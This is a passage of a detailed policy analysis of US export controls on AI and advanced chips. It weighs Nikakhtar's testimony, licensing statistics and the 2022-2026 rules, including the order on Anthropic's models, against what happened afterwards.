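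A Chinese firm that has the method still needs data to train a model. In her 2022 testimony, which she attached to the 2023 statement, Nikakhtar called for export controls on sensitive data. She argued that adversary countries were using American data to build "dangerous AI capabilities" and surveillance systems, and that American businesses should not put data storage centres there.

Data controls could slow a firm that already has the method, but only if it needs American data. A robotics company in China could collect much of the data it needs from its own machines. Nikakhtar also did not define sensitive data or explain how licensing would work for a phone app that transmits data continuously.

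### Choosing more technologies, and the work involved

Most of these changes would affect the robot method only after BIS listed it. To speed up listing, Nikakhtar proposed that companies, universities and other parts of government nominate technologies for control. BIS would publish a summary of each nomination and explain its decision, but keep the nominator's name confidential. A nominator who disagreed could appeal to an interagency committee.

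This would give Congress the explanations it had lacked since 2018. But it could be unfair to the companies a control would affect. Nikakhtar proposed appeals only for nominators. She wanted anyone nominating companies for the Entity List to certify that they had no conflict of interest, but did not ask the same of those nominating technologies. A company could therefore secretly propose a control on a rival's product.

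She also wanted BIS to write a plain-language description for each entry on the Commerce Control List, finishing the existing entries within about a year. She complained that only an engineer could reliably tell what the list covered, which made it hard for Congress to oversee. Commerce already published readable descriptions of the imports subject to special tariffs. Exporters would still need the technical entries, since a description such as "AI for coordinating robots" does not tell a company whether its product is covered.

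All this would add to BIS's workload. Kevin Wolf, who had run export licensing at BIS under President Obama, told the same hearing that the licensing system was already beyond full capacity, with well over 40,000 applications and other requests a year (Wolf, 2023, *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*). He said that BIS lacked the resources to evaluate its existing controls properly, and that studying new technologies required engineers and scientists who could earn more in industry. He asked Congress to at least double the bureau's budget.

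Nikakhtar thought attitudes mattered more. She called for "a complete culture shift on the licensing side," where she believed officials were too sympathetic to business. The House staff also stressed culture, but their evidence also supports Wolf. A former official told them that BIS had employed only one person proficient in Mandarin during that official's time there, and they cited a finding that its analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel. A change of attitude might make officials refuse more licences, but it would not give them the expertise to assess a new AI method.

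### What the licensing figures show

Nikakhtar also used licensing statistics to argue that BIS was too lenient. Each year from 2017 to 2021, it denied between 0.8% and 1.7% of applications worldwide. She added that it approved "well over 90%" of applications for China, and that only 0.7% of US exports to China needed a licence.

The worldwide denial rate is weak evidence about China. Nikakhtar reasoned that many exports to allies are exempt, so the remaining applications must involve the most sensitive cases, but many applications still concern allies. According to BIS figures, the agency denied only six of 2,155 applications for the United Kingdom in 2022. In Nikakhtar's table, military aircraft and related items accounted for roughly 15% to 20% of approvals each year, and US law requires BIS to deny licenses to export such items to China.

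Her figure for China depends on whether one counts applications that BIS returns without a decision. BIS may return an application because the applicant asks for it back, leaves out documents or turns out not to need a licence, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023). The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Approves Nearly All Tech Exports to China, Data Shows* (2022) left these applications out. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calculated the rate with and without them. Reuters journalist Shepardson reported a rate that included them, from testimony by Alan Estevez, then head of BIS.

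| Applications for China | Returned applications | Share approved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Left out | 94% | The Wall Street Journal |
| 2021 | Left out | 88% | The Wall Street Journal |
| 2018–2022, average | Left out | About 92% | CSET |
| 2018–2022, average | Counted | About 73% | CSET |
| Budget year 2022 | Counted | 69.9% | Shepardson |

Neither method is clearly better, because an exporter who withdraws a doubtful application may give up the sale, while one who turns out not to need a licence can go ahead. Nikakhtar said that licensing officers also sometimes returned applications to avoid disputes between departments, and that some exporters then shipped the goods anyway. She asked BIS to publish its reasons for returning applications, which would make the calculation more meaningful.

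Even then, a high approval rate would not prove that BIS was lenient. Wolf explained that exporters rarely apply for licences they expect the government to refuse. CSET pointed out that the State Department denied only 0.7% of applications for arms exports in the 2021 budget year. An approval rate based on the number of applications also gives large and small sales equal weight. By value, BIS denied more exports to China than it approved that year, according to CSET.

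Wolf's explanation does not show that BIS was strict enough, either. If the written policy allows a dangerous export, companies will apply to make it and officials will approve it. Wolf advised critics to examine the policy rather than individual decisions, and Nikakhtar's presumption of denial would change that policy.

Applications to export to companies on the Entity List show more closely how BIS treats risky buyers. In the first three months of 2022, BIS decided 242 of these applications for Chinese companies, approving 192, denying 19 and returning 31, according to the South China Morning Post's *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023). The Commerce Department said the approvals mainly involved low technology, though 115 of them included controlled technology.

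EAR99 was the most frequently denied category for these companies, and the House staff took this as evidence that the category contains sensitive items. But an EAR99 item usually needs a licence only because of who is buying it or how it will be used, so the denials may reflect distrust of the buyers rather than concern about the items.

None of these approval rates covers the sale of an unlisted AI method to an ordinary Chinese firm, because the seller does not apply for a licence. Nikakhtar's 0.7% figure is more relevant, but it is a share of all exports to China, including crops and fuel, so it does not show how much of the unlicensed trade was sensitive. She suggested that Congress obtain data on unlicensed exports from the government's electronic export records, though those records track goods better than methods sent by email.

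### Wolf's case for controls with allies

Wolf agreed that export controls should address a wider range of threats from China than they had since the Cold War. But he wanted the United States to identify specific items and persuade the other countries that produce them to adopt similar controls. Like Pelter in 2021, he warned that a US-only control may not stop the buyer from getting the item. He added that foreign competitors could use the income from the lost sales to overtake American companies.

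An American licence requirement for the robot method would achieve little if a British or Japanese laboratory could supply something comparable. Wolf would try to define the method in a way those governments could accept. He admitted that this was "extraordinarily difficult" for technologies such as AI.

Wolf's best example was the controls that a coalition of 38 countries had adopted against Russia after it invaded Ukraine. The invasion had given those governments a reason to act together that they did not have with China. Allies' limited legal powers were still an obstacle, and Russia could veto proposals in the existing multilateral groups it belonged to, so he wanted a new group. Nikakhtar could fairly object that a new AI method might spread before such a group existed.

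She rejected the argument that strict controls would drive American companies abroad, saying that no other country offered the same legal protections, stability and infrastructure. Her reply was mainly about the chip industry, but an AI laboratory can move more easily than a chip factory. Wolf (2024) was also worried about competitors already abroad. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, he argued that US-only controls eventually encourage both American and foreign companies to develop technologies outside the United States. He accepted that some unilateral controls are justified, and that they lose their effect at different rates. Neither he nor Nikakhtar estimated how long a unilateral control on AI methods would work.

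### What the House committee adopted

The House Foreign Affairs Committee staff adopted much of Nikakhtar's case in their 2024 review. They urged BIS to look for sensitive technologies among EAR99 items and move them onto the Commerce Control List. They also followed Nikakhtar and Steve Coonen, a former Pentagon official who testified at the same hearing, in recommending a "policy of denial" for exports to China of all items controlled for national security reasons.

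They argued that this would cost little because licensed exports of controlled items to China were worth only $1.5 billion in 2021. Yet they criticised BIS for approving $23 billion in licences for Chinese companies on the Entity List in just three months of 2022. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the $23 billion also covered EAR99 items and companies may not ship everything a licence allows. Still, the gap is so large that the cost of denial is hard to judge from the review.

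The staff also proposed definitions of the terms Congress had left undefined. They took "emerging" to mean technologies that had never been on the list, and "foundational" to mean those that BIS had removed and might need to restore. They believed Congress wanted the government to control technologies before it fully understood them, with the option of lifting the controls later. This matches Nikakhtar's view, though the law also requires agencies to weigh a control's likely effects.

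They did not recommend her system of public nominations, plain-language descriptions or licences for publication. On fundamental research, they asked Congress for "adequate safeguards" without specifying any. They also supported agreements with allies on AI, as Wolf had.

The review relies partly on Nikakhtar's testimony and written answers, so it does not independently confirm her views. It also adds evidence on disputes between departments. Wolf had stressed that Defense, State and Energy could appeal against a licence and seldom did. The staff replied that these departments had only five days to prepare a complicated appeal. In the 2019 budget year, the BIS official who chaired the first appeals committee decided 179 cases on which the departments did not agree, 23 of them against the majority.

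BIS handled about 34,000 applications that year, so those 23 decisions can explain very little of its approval rate, though they may have involved some of the most sensitive exports.

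## Controls on AI since 2022 and how her arguments have fared

The United States eventually restricted AI exports, mostly by controlling the chips that train and run AI systems rather than the AI techniques on the 2018 list.

### From techniques to chips

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It also restricted what Americans could do in advanced Chinese chip plants. *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024), a guide from the Washington International Trade Association, adds that BIS tightened controls on other countries under US arms embargoes and put more Chinese organisations on the Entity List.

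Chips were a more practical target for controls than most of the 2018 AI list, which included techniques such as computer vision that can spread in a published paper. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and an exporter can tell from a chip's specifications whether it needs a licence.

Nikakhtar warned in 2022 that developers would "design out" of narrow controls. The October 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, soon offered China the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections. Chinese buyers had about a year to stock up legally before BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023 to cover these versions. That revision was one of several rules that built on the first set, as Cleary Trade Watch's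 *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. The episode supports her warning, though BIS fixed the definition without adopting the kind of broad category she preferred.

The 2018 notice had listed "AI chipsets" among its eleven items, but BIS issued the October 2022 rules under its general powers in ECRA and did not identify the chips as Section 1758 technologies. This let BIS act first and take comments afterwards, without defining "emerging" or "foundational". In February 2024 Michael Wessel, a member of the commission that had questioned BIS in 2021, still listed those definitions among the important unsolved problems, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *February 1 2024 Hearing Transcript* (2024).

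### The rule on model weights

BIS first tried to control AI models themselves in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion covered model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it.

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips, or the private weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, anywhere in the world (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). BIS then relaxed the requirement for some destinations. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* counts 19 low-risk destinations, 25 under embargo, including China, and a middle tier of all the others.

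In 2022 Nikakhtar recommended a broad definition applied to a few dangerous countries. BIS did almost the reverse here, identifying models by a single number and starting from a worldwide requirement. In its official summary, BIS cited national security and foreign policy as grounds, which is ECRA's general standard, and did not mention Section 1758.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it intended to rescind the rule, would not enforce it and would issue a replacement, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). The older chip controls stayed in force. Exporters were unsure of their obligations because the rule had not yet been rescinded. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, said in June that she would advise clients to comply with the published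 text (Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025)).

*BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (Nikakhtar, Scheetz and colleagues, 2025), a client alert from Nikakhtar's law firm, describes the rule's withdrawal and the guidance that came with it.

### The order against Anthropic's models

The government next controlled models through an order to one company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its more restricted Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department then used export controls to ban foreigners from using Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the episode "chaotic". Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July.

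Section 1758 requires a period of public comment before the government identifies a technology, and three days was too short for one. The department was therefore probably using its power to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Unlike the 2025 rule, such an order does not set a threshold that developers can use to judge in advance whether a model will need permission. The order also applied to citizens of allied countries, whom Nikakhtar's 2022 proposal would have exempted, and American users lost access too because of the withdrawal.

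An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise called the framework voluntary "in name only." Transformer's commentary *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but called this system arbitrary. It suggested that a long feud with Anthropic, more than fear of the model, explained the order.

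### Chips in overseas data centres

Chinese companies can use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting computing time from data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

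The rule also added licence requirements for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*). That discretion makes the rule harder to work around, but a data centre with some Chinese customers may not know whether it needs those safeguards.

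BIS has long held that renting out computing time is not in itself an export, which helps explain why the licence covers the shipment of the chips. The chips were already on the Commerce Control List, so BIS did not have to identify a new technology under Section 1758. It amended the EAR through an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has addressed public comments.

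### The gaps she found in the October 2022 rules

In her May 2023 testimony, Nikakhtar called the October 2022 rules "weak" and said they could not materially slow China's progress in leading-edge chips. She also complained that a Chinese firm could escape the licence requirement by reincorporating outside China. In October 2023, BIS extended the requirement for AI chips to firms outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

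That repair later came into doubt. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the January 2025 rule had replaced the provision with a worldwide requirement, so the decision not to enforce that rule left a gap in the controls. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department published guidance confirming that Chinese-headquartered firms needed licences wherever they were. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, took the guidance as evidence that American firms had been making illicit sales. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap (Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026)). Without a count of the chips sold in that year, the scale of any sales through the gap is unknown.

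Nikakhtar also warned that goods could reach companies on the Entity List through Chinese firms that were not on it. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed ones. She described the rule for clients in *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls with New “50 Percent Rule”* (Nikakhtar, Scheetz and colleagues, 2025). Exporters had to establish who owned their customers, much as she had proposed in 2023, and treat a large minority stake by a listed company as a warning sign. But her threshold for affiliation had been 5%, and the rule did not automatically cover independent middlemen.

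The alert did not endorse the rule, but noted that ownership information is often incomplete abroad and urged companies to comment. Joseph Hoefer, whose firm represents technology companies, warned in Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) that American firms could end up "chasing ownership records" while foreign rivals moved ahead. That November the government suspended the rule until 10 November 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. The suspension reopened the gap Nikakhtar had described.

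Her criticism of the equipment controls has held up best. The 2022 rules restricted chipmaking machines only for leading-edge production, which for processors meant the 14/16-nanometre generation and smaller. Nikakhtar objected that most machines could make both older and more advanced chips with minor adjustments. In June 2026, AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* reported that Chinese firms were starting to make near-frontier chips with older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It estimated that China's several hundred machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end dies (single pieces of silicon carrying a circuit) in 2026, for Huawei to package into AI processors. Some dies will be faulty, so there will be fewer working processors. AEI also found that American and allied controls had kept the best machines out of China, which contradicts her broader claim that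 the rules could do little.

Nikakhtar's fourth complaint was that the rules ignored older chips, which go into cars, appliances and weapons. She said older chips brought in about 95% of the chip industry's revenue and that heavily subsidised Chinese plants would flood the market with them. The later AI rules did not address older chips. Her concern was mainly about market share. Controls on equipment for older chips would need help from the Netherlands and Japan, which make many of the machines. Washington has worked with both countries since 2022 on critical chipmaking equipment, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

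### "Run faster" or block

More broadly, Nikakhtar opposed a strategy known in export control circles as "run faster", in which American companies sell to China and spend the revenue on research to stay ahead. She argued that this had failed because Chinese subsidies far exceeded anything an individual American company could earn in China. She added that Chinese buyers were getting "virtually overnight" what had taken years to develop. She wanted the United States to block transfers by denying licences for critical technology, and to invest more in research at home.

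Her point about subsidies has two weaknesses. It compares the earnings of single firms with support for whole Chinese industries, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars she said had gone into plants for older chips. The subsidies would also continue if American sales stopped. Her point about transfers is stronger when the export is know-how or a machine that engineers can copy. A company that buys a finished AI chip does not learn how to make one. The argument for blocking chip sales is that the buyer gains computing power, which doesn't depend on subsidies.

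Chip companies say that Chinese revenue pays for their research. Nikakhtar repeated in 2023 that they could find customers elsewhere, and added that it was dangerous to depend on an adversary for money. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion in the year to January 2025, while controls kept its best chips out of China. This supports her argument, but a worldwide rush to build AI systems drove that growth, and equipment makers depend more on Chinese customers. Nikakhtar also argued that revenue from older chips "directly funds" leading-edge research, so she accepted the industry's premise that sales pay for innovation and disputed only whether the sales had to be in China.

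The companies also warned that strict controls would drive them abroad. Nikakhtar expected them to stay, arguing in part that Europe had an energy crisis and that China and North Korea were making Asia less stable. Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, have stayed in the United States.

But American firms can lose business without moving. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to avoid unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage. Reinsch and Junusova (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argued that the controls were pushing China to replace American chip-design software and services, weakening the lead they were meant to protect. The controls can't be the only cause of this shift, because China had adopted a national chip policy in 2014, eight years before the October rules (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls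 and China*, 2025). But the controls may have given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers they had previously avoided.

The Trump administration has since moved partly back towards allowing sales. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing case by case, subject to security conditions, applications to export the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China (BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)). This policy conflicts with Nikakhtar's 2023 recommendation of a presumption of denial for all sensitive technology.

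### Her claims about China's lead

Nikakhtar's case against "run faster" depended partly on how far China had already advanced. In 2022 she claimed that China was "vastly ahead" in AI, which does not fit general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and Chinese companies had to catch up. She may have been thinking of surveillance, which she discussed in the same testimony, but she did not limit her claim to it.

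In December 2026 the strongest public models are American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The lag of open-weight models only roughly indicates China's position, because Alibaba and others keep some of their best models closed and American laboratories have stronger unreleased systems.

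In 2023 she told the House subcommittee that China had surpassed the rest of the world in 37 of 44 key technologies, including AI. Her source was the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker, which calculates each country's share of the most-cited 10% of papers on each technology over a five-year period. A high share may point to future strength, but the index does not measure products, factories or unpublished company research. Researchers who often cite their compatriots can also raise their country's score. In the tracker, China led in machine learning, while the United States led in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, and in the design and manufacture of advanced chips. The tracker supports a much narrower claim than hers, that China had become a leading producer of AI research.

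In 2022 she wrote that China would probably be in a position to dominate the global chip industry by 2025 if it acquired an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits and is made only by the Dutch company ASML. She thought Chinese engineers could copy in three years what had taken ASML twenty to develop. China did not get the machine and did not come to dominate the industry, so that forecast was never tested. But she had also said, without that condition, that China was only a few years from independence in chips, and in late 2026 its AI companies still want American chips.

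In February 2024, she again raised China's strength in hardware, telling the US-China commission that Americans had "become coders" and let China take over production. She was discussing Chinese equipment inside American networks, and she proposed that companies audit their supply chains for components that someone could tamper with.

### What the controls changed

The clearest effect of blocking exports is that China lacks a lithography machine that ASML has not been licensed to sell it. The Dutch government had withheld the licence since 2019, after American pressure, so this barrier predated the October 2022 rules and depended on an ally. It supports Nikakhtar's case for denying China critical tools, and equally the case for working with other supplier countries.

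The chip controls' effect on Chinese AI is harder to determine. American companies already led in large language models before October 2022, so the controls did not create that lead. Chinese developers could also learn from published research, use chips they had bought earlier and rent others abroad, all of which weakened the controls. Gregory Allen, an analyst who testified to the Senate in December 2025, described one alternative outcome without the ban on advanced chips as "possible, perhaps even likely" (Allen, 2025, *Written Testimony*), but this can't be checked directly.

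Hardware comparisons give firmer evidence that China was short of computing power. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the British research institute BISI, put Huawei's best chips at 60–70% of the capability of Nvidia's H200. It estimated that China could make hundreds of thousands of these chips while Nvidia made millions. Chinese firms would have wanted Nvidia's chips in any case, so the controls probably reduced their computing power. It is much less certain whether that added weeks or years to their lag.

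The Business Times, citing unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centres. If that is right, Moonshot had kept up partly by using American chips that the earlier rules did not keep from it.
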